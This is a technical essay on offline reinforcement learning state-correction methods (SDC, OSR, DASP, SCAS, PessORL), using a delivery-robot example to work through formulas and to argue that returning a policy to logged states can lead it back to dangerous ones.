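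With one sample in each group, MMD² is 2 × (1 − similarity). If the Gaussian has a width of 10 centimeters and the predicted position is 2 centimeters from the target, the similarity is 0.98 and MMD² is 0.04. MMD² rises to 0.79 at 10 centimeters and 2.00 at 50 centimeters. It is also 2.00 at one meter, so bringing the robot from one meter to 50 centimeters barely reduces it. This is probably part of why large noise fails.

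The full SDC objective is:

maximize E[Q(s, a)] with a chosen by π in s, subject to E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s))] ≤ η

The policy should choose actions with high Q-values in logged states, while the next states predicted when it acts from perturbed states stay close to the logged next states. Zhang and colleagues limit the average discrepancy between these next states to η = 0.05. In training, the limit becomes a penalty whose weight rises while the average discrepancy is above η. Because the limit applies to the average over the dataset, close matches in most states can offset a large miss in one.

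SDC restricts the states that actions lead to rather than the actions. If two steering commands take the robot to the same spot, they get the same penalty, even if the drivers only used one of them. Zhang and colleagues stress that this distinguishes SDC from methods that keep actions close to the logged ones, and that the difference remains without the noise.

SDC steers more strongly toward places the logged robot visited more often. Suppose the robot passed a lamppost on the right in 90 percent of the logged trips and on the left in 10 percent, and the two sides are far enough apart to have a similarity of 0. A policy that always passes on the right has an MMD² of 1 + 0.82 − 1.8 = 0.02, where 0.82 is 0.9² + 0.1². A policy that always passes on the left has an MMD² of 1 + 0.82 − 0.2 = 1.62. These values would be the same if the left were the faster side, because the formula uses only the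 frequencies.

### OSR: the action that leads to the logged next state

Predicting a whole next state is hard when the state contains many measurements. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by reversing the problem. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two consecutive states and estimates which action connects them. For the logged data, Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

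I(a | s, s′) = π_β(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, π_β)

Here π_β is the behavior policy, and the denominator is the overall probability of reaching s′ from s under that policy. Suppose the drivers steered left 20 percent of the time at s and otherwise went straight. Steering left led to s′ with probability 0.9, and going straight led there with probability 0.1. The overall probability of reaching s′ is then 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If the robot reached s′, the probability that the driver had steered left is 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent, even though drivers usually went straight.

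OSR adds noise to the state s and leaves the next state s′ unchanged, because s′ is the destination. It then trains the inverse model on both the original and the perturbed transitions. The perturbed transitions keep the logged action, although the command that took the robot from 60 to 61 centimeters from the curb would not take it from 52 to 61. The action label is therefore only approximately right, and the approximation gets worse as the noise increases.

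The policy then learns to copy the inverse model's action:

minimize KL( I(· | ŝ, s′) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ), averaged over the original and perturbed lines

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is large when the policy gives a low probability to actions that are likely under the inverse model. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ, it is the squared difference between their centers divided by 2σ². If the inverse model's center is a steering angle of 10 degrees, the policy's center is 4 degrees and σ is 3 degrees, the divergence is 36/18 = 2. OSR replaces the prediction in step 4 with an estimate of the right action, and step 5 compares actions instead of states.

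The place to return to is nevertheless almost the same as in SDC. Jiang, Yao and Tan prove that, under certain assumptions, minimizing the OSR term gives the same policy as minimizing

KL( P(s′ | s, π_β) ‖ P(s′ | ŝ, π) ),

which makes the next states reached from the perturbed state match the next states in the log. They describe this as a KL version of SDC. One of the assumptions is that the behavior policy would go to nearly the same places from ŝ as from s, which is reasonable for small noise but not next to a drop.

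Copying the drivers' actions can go wrong when they steered in different directions. OSR's policy outputs a single bell curve of actions. If the drivers split evenly between steering 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right of the lamppost, the bell curve with the lowest average divergence is centered at 0 degrees, straight at the lamppost, with a spread of about 20 degrees. Only the rest of the training objective would push the policy to one side. Mao and colleagues note that the distributions these methods model often have several peaks.

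### DASP: any state with enough data

SDC and OSR send the robot back to the states that followed one particular logged state. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unnecessarily strict because it can keep the policy from finding better routes that are also safe. Their method, DASP, lets the robot return to any region where the data are dense. They also define an OOD state as one that the behavior policy rarely visits, so a state can be OOD even if it appears in the log.

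Before clipping, the correction objective is:

maximize E[log d_β(ŝ′)], where ŝ′ is the next state when π acts from ŝ

Here d_β is the density of states under the behavior policy. Because of the logarithm, doubling the density is worth the same whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

d_β is unknown, so DASP estimates it with three small networks trained together on the logged data. One network compresses a state and an action into a short code, another compresses the next state into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from a code. Training penalizes poor reconstructions, codes that stray far from a standard bell curve, and disagreement between the two codes. After training, the first network and the decoder can predict where an action will lead. DASP then uses the same training loss to measure how well the predicted state fits the logged data, treating a low loss as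 a sign of high density.

The networks learn both tasks from the same logged data, so they are least reliable far from it. The decoder is trained only to reconstruct logged states, and it may map an unusual combination of state and action to a next state that resembles the logged ones more than the real next state would.

DASP then clips the density score at a threshold τ. Jiang, Jiang and Tan explain that they don't want to maximize the density, only to make sure there is enough of it. The printed formula clips the training loss, which falls as density rises, so it needs a minus sign to match this aim. The main text doesn't give a value for τ or write out the clip function, but a natural reading is

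clipped score = min(log d_β(ŝ′), τ)

The clip matters for a log like the robot company's, where the robot stuck against the fence left 2,400 lines and a clean crossing left 20. If the two spots are the same size, the fence has 120 times the density, so its log density is higher by ln 120, or about 4.8. Without the clip, the fence would score about 4.8 points higher than the crossing, before weighting. With it, both spots score τ if τ is at or below the crossing's log density, so the policy gains nothing by returning to the fence instead.

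All states above the threshold get the same score, whether they have 20 lines or 2,400 and whether deliveries there usually succeed or fail. Below the threshold, denser states still score higher, so a policy in an empty area learns to head toward more data. Clipping density therefore makes it similar to support with a cut-off.

The complete DASP objective adds the clipped score to the Q-value:

maximize E[Q(s, a)] + α × E[clipped score], with the Q-value taken in logged states and the score in perturbed ones

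In tests of different α values, 0.1 worked best for two simulated robots and 0.05 for a third. With α = 0.1, an unclipped advantage of 4.8 for the fence would count as much as 0.48 points of Q-value.

A policy can also follow the slope of the density. *CDSA* (2024) computes the direction in which the log density of the state rises fastest, then uses an inverse dynamics model to find an action that moves the agent that way. Suppose the robot's logged distances from the curb follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10. At 70 centimeters, the slope of the log density is −(70 − 50)/10² = −0.2 per centimeter, which points back toward the curb. At 50 centimeters, the slope is 0. Following the slope therefore leads the robot to the nearest peak in the data, which could well be at the fence.

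### Where reward and value enter

Deleting the reward column from the robot's log would not change the correction terms in SDC, OSR or DASP for any given policy. SDC could still train U on pairs of states, and M on states, actions and next states. M also predicts rewards, but the MMD compares only next states. OSR could still train its inverse model, and DASP its three networks.

The correction terms don't include a failure label. They use only states, actions and next states, so they can't distinguish a fall from an arrival at a customer's door except by how often each occurs. They are forms of *plain state correction*, which treats all logged states as equally good places to return to or ranks them by density alone. Mao and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor behavior when many logged states are poor, and their own method weights the target by value.

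Rewards still influence the final policy through the Q-values, but in SDC and DASP the Q-term applies only in logged states and the correction term only in perturbed ones. In these two methods, Q-values affect actions in perturbed states only indirectly, because the same network selects actions in both kinds of state and tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. OSR uses Q-values in both kinds of state, but it fits them only to the original log, so they are extrapolations in perturbed states.

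SDC and OSR also change the Q-values by adding a penalty from Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy chooses and raises those of logged actions, so it again favors whatever is in the log. Mao and colleagues explain that both methods need the penalty because their correction terms deal only with OOD states, not OOD actions.

Jiang, Yao and Tan also propose a variant called OSR-v, in which state correction works on Q-values directly. In perturbed states, it raises the Q-values of the inverse model's actions and lowers those of the policy's own actions. They show that this is approximately the same as raising the value of logged next states and lowering the value of the states that the policy would reach. OSR-v raises the value of a next state because the state is in the log, whatever rewards followed it, so it doesn't use values to decide which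 logged states are good.

### The case for treating density as safety

Jiang, Jiang and Tan write in their abstract that DASP promotes a return to "in-distribution (safe) regions". The OSR paper had already used the phrase "in-sample(safe) states" in 2023, and it describes healthcare decisions with safe consequences as ones that generate reliable trajectories. Both papers call a state safe if the learner has the data to handle it.

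One DASP experiment relies on the same idea. In logged states, it compares actions chosen by a well-trained policy, which are labeled safe, with actions chosen at random, which are labeled unsafe. The density score was clearly higher for the well-trained policy's actions. This suggests that the score can detect actions that lead away from the data, but the experiment didn't check whether any of the random actions caused a fall.

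The paper treats dense regions as safe because decisions there rest on enough data. If the robot strays onto the railway embankment, where it has no data, its Q-values and next-state predictions are guesses. A separate safety check trained on the same log would be unreliable there too. Whatever definition of safety the company prefers, a model can't learn to apply it reliably without enough data.

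Known dangers are also easier to handle than unknown ones. If the robot often tipped over on a particular ramp and the reward counts falls, the log contains the evidence, and the Q-values can steer the policy away from the ramp. The log has no such evidence about the embankment. The clipped form of DASP suits this difference because the density term keeps the robot where its Q-values are trustworthy, and the Q-values determine which well-covered states it goes to. On this view, it doesn't matter that the correction term contains no reward, because rewards enter through the Q-values.

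A policy that returns at the first deviation also largely avoids the compounding mistakes known from imitation learning, even if the logged state it returns to is not especially good. The 2025 preprint of the DASP paper adds that density-based safety requirements are common in online control, and cites work on Lyapunov density models, which aim to keep a learned controller close to its training data.

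Density can carry some information about failures. Suppose the robot company logs 10,000 trips of 600 seconds each, with one line per second, and 100 trips end in a fall that stops the recording. Only 100 of the log's 6 million lines, or one in 60,000, show a robot on its side, so a density cut-off could exclude most falls without any failure labels. This works only if falls stop the recording, and it doesn't exclude the seconds before a fall, which can look like any other part of a trip.

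## The argument that a return to the data can be a return to danger

A state-correction method can work exactly as designed and still bring the policy to a place where it is likely to fail. Mao and colleagues write that correcting a policy to all logged states "impartially could be problematic", particularly if many of those states are suboptimal. By suboptimal they mean low in value, like a simulated robot that runs badly, so their warning doesn't yet cover danger. Extending it to danger takes four premises:

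1. The log determines where the policy returns.
2. The log contains states from which failure is likely.
3. From some out-of-distribution (OOD) states, the nearest or densest logged states are dangerous ones.
4. Nothing else in training overrides the pull toward them.

Plain state correction satisfies the first premise by design. SDC and OSR train the policy to reach the states that came next in the log, and DASP trains it to reach states with enough data. The other premises can fail, depending on who collected the log, when the recording stopped and how strongly rewards affect the policy.

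### Returning in proportion to the data

Suppose a delivery robot that has strayed can rejoin its logged routes at a steep ramp or on a flat stretch of sidewalk. The log contains 900 visits to the ramp, 810 of which ended in a fall, and 100 visits to the sidewalk, 10 of which ended in a fall. If the robot returns to each place in proportion to its visits, and then drives as well as the original drivers did, its chance of falling is

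0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

This is also the share of all 1,000 visits that ended in a fall, because returning in proportion to the data reproduces the log's failure rate, however high it is. Flipping a coin between the two places would lower the chance of a fall to 0.50, and always choosing the sidewalk would lower it to 0.10.

Some training objectives can do worse than proportional return. Suppose the logged robots went from one spot to the ramp 90 percent of the time and to the sidewalk 10 percent of the time. SDC's penalty is almost as low for a policy that always goes to the ramp as for one that matches the split (0.02 against 0, as in the lamppost example). The robot may then return to the ramp every time and fall 90 percent of the time. If DASP's threshold is low enough, it gives both places the same score, so its correction term favors neither the ramp nor the sidewalk.

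Density depends on the number of lines in the log, not the number of visits. If a visit to the ramp lasts 10 seconds before the robot falls or gets away, and a visit to the sidewalk lasts 60 seconds, the ramp has 9,000 lines and the sidewalk 6,000. Returning in proportion to lines gives a failure chance of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. If the robot got stuck on the ramp before falling, the ramp would have more lines and the failure chance would be higher.

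### When the log contains no failures

The argument does not apply if every logged state is safe. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such data can make a policy safe even if the rewards are wrong. In one experiment, they trained policies for a simulated one-legged robot, whose task was to hop forward, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign flipped. These policies often scored better than the policy that had collected the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favored staying upright.

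They trace this to pessimism, which penalizes actions that may lead outside the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the constrained problem of maximizing the given reward while staying within dataset support over the long run. From this they conclude that offline reinforcement learning is safe "as long as the data only contains safe states".

The reasoning is sound for a policy that stays in support. If no logged state is a failure and the policy never leaves the logged states, it never fails. This holds even in states that only a skilled driver can handle. If the robot is two meters from the edge of the loading dock at full speed, driving over the edge would take it out of support, so a policy that stays in support must brake in time.

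State correction offers less protection because it accounts for only the next step. It can bring the robot back to that position near the edge even if the policy cannot brake from there. A failure-free log is therefore enough to ensure safety for a policy that stays in support indefinitely, but not for one that only returns to support.

Li and colleagues expect many logs to have a helpful bias because, in robotics and healthcare, qualified people usually collect the data or someone steps in before a catastrophe. However, logs collected by qualified people can still contain failures. Nearly one in ten of the sepsis patients in Fatemi and colleagues' records died under doctors' care.

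An engineer could instead delete the failed trips. In the example, this leaves 90 visits to the ramp and 90 to the sidewalk, all successful. A robot that returns in proportion to the remaining data would choose each place half the time, and its chance of falling would drop from 0.82 to 0.50. But the ramp would now look as safe as the sidewalk in the log, even though it is as dangerous as before. The safety result for failure-free data doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that logged next states follow the environment's transition probabilities, and deleting the falls violates that assumption.

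### When recording stops at a failure

Recording often stops when something goes wrong, so a log may contain many approaches to failure but little of what follows. This weakens the claim that dangerous states are the densest in the data. It does less to weaken the claim that they are sometimes the nearest, since a robot pushed toward a curb is close to the logged states of other robots that drifted toward it.

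Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of early stopping with a small grid containing a key and some lava. In their dataset, trajectories that touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued to the end of the episode. An agent that reached the key could also stay there indefinitely, so the longest trajectories were those that ended at the key. A pessimistic method found the key with any of the three false rewards, but behavior cloning failed. The pessimistic method started from the lowest possible values, so it treated a trajectory that stopped early as having the worst return. This made the early stop work like a failure label, although nobody had labeled the data.

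Plain state correction can't use an early stop in this way, because it doesn't depend on how long a trajectory continues after the next state. DASP still benefits from the lower density around failures. SDC and OSR benefit much less, because their targets depend on what followed a particular state, not on how common that state is in the whole log.

In the robot company's log of 10,000 trips, 100 trips ended in a fall. Suppose a wheel dropped off the curb five seconds before each fall, and in 10 other cases a wheel was off the curb for five seconds before a driver saved the robot. Then 550 of the log's about 6 million lines have a wheel off the curb, and a density threshold could easily exclude them. But if a passer-by pushes the robot into a similar position, those 550 lines are the relevant training examples for SDC and OSR, and 500 of them, or 91 percent, come from robots that were about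 to fall.

The training target makes this worse. For both methods, if the logged state is two seconds before a fall, the target is the state one second before the fall. For the last logged state before the fall, the target is a robot lying on its side. In this region, the policy learns to reproduce the logged falls instead of recovering from unfamiliar states. The log also contains ten rescues, whose targets lead away from a fall, but the falls outnumber them.

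The benefit of early stopping also depends on the company's recording rules. If recording stops when a robot completes a delivery but continues for 20 minutes after a fall, until someone collects the robot, 100 falls produce 120,000 lines of a robot lying still. Lying on its side then becomes one of the most common states in the log. Li and colleagues caution that a dataset's bias can conflict with what the user wants, and that even the right reward would then not produce the right behavior.

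The premise is only that *some* OOD states lie next to dangerous logged states. A robot that drifts slightly off a busy sidewalk will usually be closest to logged states on the sidewalk, most of which were safe. The danger of returning to the data depends on where disturbances push the robot, which the log may not show.

### Whether rewards can override the pull

In state-correction methods that also maximize Q-values, the rewards could steer the robot away from the ramp. This requires the reward-seeking term and the correction term to affect the same action. Mao and colleagues' own method is called SCAS, after its two aims of state correction and action suppression. It maximizes

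(1 − λ) × E[Q(s, π(s))] + λ × (correction term at ŝ),

where ŝ is the perturbed version of the logged state s, and λ is 0.25 in the main experiments. SCAS also weights its correction by value, which makes it different from plain state correction, but its Q-value and its correction apply in different states, as DASP's do. Both methods train their Q-functions only on logged transitions, so neither learns what an action in ŝ would lead to in the long run.

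The two terms can still apply to nearly the same states, because the noise is tiny. Mao and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to states that, in most of their datasets, they have normalized so that a typical measurement varies by about 1. If the robot's distance from the curb varies by 20 centimeters, the noise moves it by about 0.6 millimeters. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many perturbed states are almost the same as the originals.

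A policy network gives practically the same action in two states that are 0.6 millimeters apart, so the reward term and the correction term have to compromise. Suppose the Q-value is highest when the robot steers 10 degrees away from the ramp, and the correction term is highest when it goes straight toward it. If both fall off equally steeply with the square of the distance from the angle where they peak, λ = 0.25 gives a compromise of 7.5 degrees. Close to the data, the reward term therefore overrides most of the pull toward the ramp, provided that the reward accounts for falls and the Q-values are accurate.

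Suppose a passer-by pushes the robot 20 centimeters sideways. That is 333 times the noise scale, and neither term has trained the policy there, so its action depends on how the network extrapolates. The reward doesn't override the pull toward the log, but that pull is also an extrapolation. The argument that correction leads to danger is therefore hardest to assess in the states that state correction is meant for.

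More noise would cover such states, but it would also let the network satisfy the two terms separately. With perturbations of 20 centimeters, a flexible network can steer 10 degrees away in the logged state and go straight toward the ramp in the perturbed one. The Q-value then has no effect on what the robot does after a push. In Mao and colleagues' tests on four simulated maze tasks, noise of 0.001 or 0.01 worked best. Performance dropped sharply with noise of 1, which they attribute to a corrupted learning signal, and was also worse with no noise.

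Another of their results suggests that the correction term can be powerful. When they set λ to 1, which removes the Q-value term, SCAS still performed well on most tasks. They suggest that this is because its value weights already favor good next states. A plain correction term has no such preference, so if it dominated training, the policy would go wherever the logged trajectories mostly went, including onto the ramp.

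The fourth premise is therefore weakest near the data, where published methods apply both terms to nearly the same states. It is stronger when the disturbance is larger or the correction term has a large weight.

### Is a known danger better than an unknown one?

A defender of state correction could accept all four premises and still prefer the ramp to the railway embankment, because the log records what happens on the ramp and the policy can use that to find a way out. Mao and colleagues' map supports this, since the unfamiliar states on it have extremely low values.

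Whether the policy can learn to avoid falling on the ramp depends on why some robots stayed upright. Suppose the 90 robots that stayed upright had all braked, while the 810 that fell had all kept their speed. The log then contains a safe action, and the rewards show which one it is. A policy that learns to brake never falls on the ramp, and its overall chance of falling after a proportional return is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. But suppose instead that the ramp was icy, and that all 900 robots braked and one in ten stayed upright by luck. The log then contains no better action, and the chance remains 0.82. The two logs have the same visits and falls and differ only in the actions.

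A policy can also fail to recover from a state even when recovery is possible. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboRecover* by starting policies for simulated robot arms in the middle of tasks that had already gone off course. They call such a state recoverable if the original task still makes sense and other policies could complete it. They had four policies attempt each candidate state five times and kept the states with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 attempts, so at least one policy had recovered from every state in the benchmark.

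In one of the two simulators, policies recovered from states taken from their own failed runs only 15 to 20 percent of the time, while other policies recovered from the same states 58 to 70 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the states, since they used only failed runs and discarded cases in which the original policy had already corrected itself. The policies also acted on camera images and written instructions and were not trained with state correction. Still, the results support the distinction between a state that some policy can escape and a state that a particular policy can escape.

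A policy can be good at its tasks and still recover poorly from off-course states. On the other simulator, one policy completed 98.83 percent of tasks from the usual starting positions but recovered from only 48.00 percent of the off-course states. Another completed fewer tasks from the usual positions (94.17 percent) but recovered more often (64.40 percent). Li and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may have helped the second policy.

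An offline learner can inherit the behavior policy's failures because its data lacks the actions that policy never tried. If the original drivers failed on the ramp because they never tried braking, the log has no braking on the ramp. A method like OSR, which copies the actions that connect logged states, would then reproduce the failures. Preventing them would require an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, which offline methods are designed to avoid.

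The defender's reply does not hold for dead-ends. Every policy eventually fails from a dead-end, so accurate predictions can help the robot foresee the failure but not avoid it. An unfamiliar state can't be more likely to lead to failure, although the failure might come sooner or do more damage.

For states between a safe sidewalk and a dead-end, the comparison depends on the chance of falling in the known place and in the unfamiliar one. If the policy would fall 90 percent of the time on the ramp, the unfamiliar place is worse only if the chance of falling there is above 90 percent. If the known place is a sidewalk with a 10 percent chance of falling, that threshold drops to 10 percent. The reply is therefore persuasive for mildly bad states but not for very dangerous ones. A correction term based on density alone treats both cases the same way.

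### Pessimistic values for unfamiliar states

Some methods build the preference for known states into the value function. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) propose PessORL in *Dealing with the Unknown*, which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar states and raises those of logged ones. PessORL detects unfamiliar states by training several models to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree. The higher values of familiar states are meant to draw the agent back to them.

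PessORL, which draws an agent back toward familiar states, was tested in simulated mazes with about 1,000 expert trajectories, all from the same start to the same goal. In the tests, the agent started at random points, many of which the expert had never visited, and PessORL outperformed the other methods. The familiar region was a nearly optimal path to the goal, so returning to it was what the agent needed. The test doesn't show what would happen if the familiar region led to danger.

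To see the effect on a bad but familiar state, consider the size of the adjustment. When the learned policy chooses actions as the behavior policy did, each update changes a state's value by

−ε × (d_φ(s) / d_β(s) − 1).

Here ε sets the strength of the adjustment, d_β(s) is the share of the data in state s, and d_φ(s) is the share of the penalty's weight placed on s, which is larger for unfamiliar states. The adjustment lowers the value of s if d_φ(s) is larger than d_β(s). If d_φ(s) is smaller, it raises the value, whether or not s is a good state.

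Suppose the penalty weight ε is 5. A cracked stretch of pavement where robots often tip over has a true value of −10 and makes up 10 percent of the data and 1 percent of the states sampled for the penalty. A side street has a true value of 9 and makes up 2 percent of the data and 10 percent of the states sampled for the penalty. Starting from the correct values, one update raises the pavement's value by 4.5 to −5.5 and lowers the side street's by 20 to −11. The pavement now has the higher value, so the robot would prefer it to the side street even though it often tips over there.

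PessORL also includes the CQL penalty, and Li and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the learned values stay at or below the true ones if that penalty is large enough relative to ε. But a penalty that lowers the values of both places by the same amount doesn't change their order. Pessimism ranks a known bad state above a good unfamiliar one when their adjustments differ by more than their true values do. In this example, the adjustments differ by 24.5 and the true values by 19. The steep ramp, with a 90 percent chance of losing 50 points and a 10 percent chance of earning 10, has a value of −44. If it were the known state, the same adjustments would leave it far below the side street.

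The penalty makes such reversals more likely for good places. Among equally unfamiliar states, it weights each in proportion to the exponential of its estimated value, so a state with an estimate of 9 gets about 8,100 times as much weight as one with an estimate of 0. The reasoning is that a state that already has a low value doesn't need a large penalty. This is sensible if high estimates for unfamiliar states are mostly errors, but harmful if the side street really is that good.

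Li and colleagues prove that, with a large enough ε, the average learned value over the logged states is higher than the average over the unfamiliar states that the penalty targets. This does not guarantee the ranking of any particular pair of states, such as the cracked pavement and the side street.

Lowering a state's value also does not directly change what the robot does. The Q-value updates use only logged states, so the lowered values of unfamiliar states never enter them directly. Those values affect the robot's choices mainly through how the network generalizes from one state to another. The pull back to the data therefore depends partly on extrapolation, as state correction does after a large push.

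Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes gives unfamiliar states and actions values that are too low. They blame this for the method often doing worse than behavior cloning on datasets that include expert behavior. On the expert dataset for a simulated running robot, it scored 71.3 and cloning scored 94.2. These scores measure how well the robot runs, so they show that excessive pessimism hurts performance, but not that it leads to dangerous states.

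Pessimism about the side street can still be the right choice. If the street has a value of 9 if it is fine and −50 if the robot will tip over, it is better than the cracked pavement only when the chance that it is fine is above about 68 percent. The disagreement between PessORL's models measures uncertainty about where the robot will be next, not the chance that it will fall.

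## Steering toward high-value logged states

PessORL raises the value of familiar states regardless of what happened in them. SCAS leaves the values unchanged and steers the robot toward next states in the logged data that have high estimated value, which makes it a value-aware form of state correction. Mao and colleagues derive SCAS from a single trade-off, and the steps of the derivation determine which dangers the value estimates can help the robot avoid.

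### A trade-off between value and the log

Take a logged state s, and let N(s′ | s) be the probability that a logged robot in s was in s′ one step later, whichever action its driver chose. Plain state correction uses N as its target. SCAS looks for a target T that leads to better states without departing too far from N:

maximize over T: α × E[V(s′)] − KL(T ‖ N), with s′ drawn from T

The first term rewards high-value next states, and the second charges for every departure from the logged frequencies. The constant α sets how much departure a given gain in value can buy. The best target is

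N*(s′ | s) = N(s′ | s) × exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the average of exp(αV(s′)) over the logged next states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best target, substitute it into the trade-off. The score of any candidate T turns out to be log Z(s) − KL(T ‖ N*). The first part doesn't depend on T, and the second is never negative and is zero only when T equals N*.

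In the ramp and sidewalk example, 90 percent of the logged robots went from one spot to the ramp, where 90 percent of them fell, and 10 percent went to the sidewalk, where 10 percent fell. If the reward is 1 for getting through upright and 0 for falling, the ramp has a value of 0.1 and the sidewalk 0.9. With α = 5, the ramp's share of the target is proportional to 0.9 × e^0.5, or 1.48, and the sidewalk's to 0.1 × e^4.5, or 9.00, so the robot returns to the ramp 14 percent of the time. If it then drives as well as the logged drivers, its chance of falling is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or 0.21.

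| α | Share returned to the ramp | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

At α = 0, the target is the distribution of logged states, so the chance of falling is the same as under proportional return. As α grows, that chance approaches 0.10, the rate on the sidewalk, and can't go lower.

The trade-off at α = 5 also explains why the target keeps some of the ramp. Copying the log scores 0.90, which is five times the average value of 0.18 with no penalty. Always choosing the sidewalk scores 4.5 − ln 10, or 2.20, where ln 10 is the penalty for leaving out the ramp, which took 90 percent of the traffic. N* scores 2.35, higher than either.

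The target still weights states by how often they were logged, so a large enough imbalance in the log can outweigh the values. If 999 of 1,000 logged robots had gone to the ramp, the target at α = 5 would still send the robot there 95 percent of the time, and the robot would fall 86 percent of the time overall.

### From the target to a training loss

The policy can't choose its next state, only an action. SCAS therefore trains the policy so that its predicted next state from a perturbed state matches the target for the original state:

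minimize KL( N*(· | s) ‖ M(· | ŝ, π(ŝ)) )

As in SDC, M is a learned dynamics model and ŝ is the logged state s with a little noise added. Only one term of this divergence depends on the policy, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average of log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ)) over next states s′ drawn from N*.

SDC trained a separate model, U, to produce its target states. SCAS doesn't need one because the logged next states are already samples from N. Weighting each logged line by exp(αV(s′))/Z(s) turns an average over the log into an average over N*. At the spot near the ramp, Z is 10.49 for α = 5, so a line leading to the ramp has a weight of 0.16 and one leading to the sidewalk has 8.6.

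Z(s) is hard to compute. It is an average over everything that could follow s, while a log of continuous measurements usually contains each exact state once, with one next state. Mao and colleagues replace Z(s) with exp(αV(s)), which gives the weight

exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))).

Since Z(s) depends only on the starting state, this replacement doesn't change the preference between two next states from the same spot. If the spot near the ramp has a value of 0.18, the weights become 0.67 for the ramp and 36.6 for the sidewalk, so the sidewalk line still counts about 55 times as much. The replacement does change how much the spot counts compared with other spots, and its average weight is now 4.3 instead of 1. The average of an exponential is never lower than the exponential of the average, so spots whose next states differ widely in value get extra weight. This probably helps, since direction matters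 most at those spots.

The last step simplifies the logarithm. If M predicts a bell curve with a fixed spread around one predicted state, then log M(s′) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the prediction and s′. Maximizing the log-likelihood then means minimizing the weighted squared error, and the complete objective is

maximize (1 − λ) × E[Q(s, π(s))] − λ × E[w × ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²], where w = exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))), with a maximum of 50.

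The minus sign before the squared error differs from the paper's printed objective, which adds the error inside a maximization. Taken literally, the printed version would reward the policy for missing its target. The derivation supports the minus sign, because the squared error replaced a log-likelihood that the policy was supposed to increase.

Mao and colleagues use α = 5, λ = 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The weight reaches its maximum of 50 when the value rises by about 0.78 in one step. They normalize Q in the first term of the objective but not in the weight, so the effect of α = 5 depends on the units of the reward. Suppose a simulated running robot earns about 5 points per step with γ = 0.99, so that steady running has a value of about 500. A rise of one point, or 0.2 percent, then gives the maximum weight, and a drop of one point gives a weight of 0.007. Unless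 the rewards are rescaled, the weight in such a task is nearly binary.

When logged robots went different ways, the prediction with the lowest weighted squared error is the weighted average of their positions. Suppose the ramp starts one meter to the left and the sidewalk one meter to the right. The prediction is then 0.8 meters to the left at α = 0 and 0.7 meters to the right at α = 5. Value weighting moves the average toward the better side, but the robot still aims at a point between the ramp and the sidewalk.

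Each logged line has only one next state, so the weight mostly sets how strongly that line competes with the Q-value. In the earlier example, the Q-value favors steering 10 degrees away from the ramp, the correction term favors going straight toward it, and λ = 0.25 with a weight of 1 produces a compromise of 7.5 degrees. If the logged step lowered the value from 0.6 to 0.1, its weight is 0.08 and the policy steers 9.7 degrees away. If the logged step raised the value from 0.1 to 0.6, its weight is 12 and the policy steers only 2 degrees away. SCAS therefore follows the log mainly where the logged step raised the value, which weakens the premise that nothing overrides the pull toward dangerous states.

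### Unfamiliar actions

SDC and OSR add the CQL penalty because their correction terms don't deal with OOD actions. Mao and colleagues argue that the SCAS term handles both OOD states and OOD actions, and they support this with experiments and two propositions.

Without the noise, the term penalizes the policy in a logged state whenever its predicted next state is far from the logged next state. An action that leads somewhere the logged robots never went from that state gets a large penalty, so the policy avoids it, and the action's inflated Q-value stays out of the training targets of earlier steps. The noise is small enough that the same reasoning applies approximately.

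This suppresses unfamiliar consequences but doesn't penalize an unfamiliar action with a familiar result. The protection also depends on the weight, because the Q-term competes with the penalty. In the earlier state, braking and coasting have Q-values of 3 and 4, and the network wrongly estimates 9 for accelerating. If normalization divides the Q-values by 4, accelerating gains 0.75 × 5/4, or 0.94, over coasting in the Q-term. With a weight of 1, the penalty outweighs this gain once accelerating takes the robot about 1.9 units from the logged next state, where a typical measurement varies by about 1 unit across the data. That distance falls to 0.6 with a weight of 12 and rises to 6.8 with a weight of 0.08.

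The penalty against untried actions is weakest where the logged driver made a bad move. This is partly desirable, because copying a bad move is pointless, but the policy must then rely on its Q-values where the log contains the fewest good alternatives.

### When every logged next state is bad

N* can only redistribute probability among next states that the log contains, because if N(s′ | s) is zero, N*(s′ | s) is zero for any α. If all the robots at one spot went to the ramp because a fence blocked the other side at the time, the target is the ramp whether α is 0 or 500.

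A similar problem arises when the better place is more than one step away. Suppose the robot can reach only two positions on the ramp within a second, with values of 0.10 and 0.15. At α = 5, the better one gets only 1.28 times the weight of the worse one. If the sidewalk is three seconds away in the other direction, its value of 0.9 affects the choice only to the extent that it has raised the values of the states in between.

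In a log of continuous measurements, "from the same spot" means from nearby spots that the policy network treats alike. A rescue recorded 30 centimeters away can help only if the network generalizes across that distance, because the noise moves the robot by less than a millimeter.

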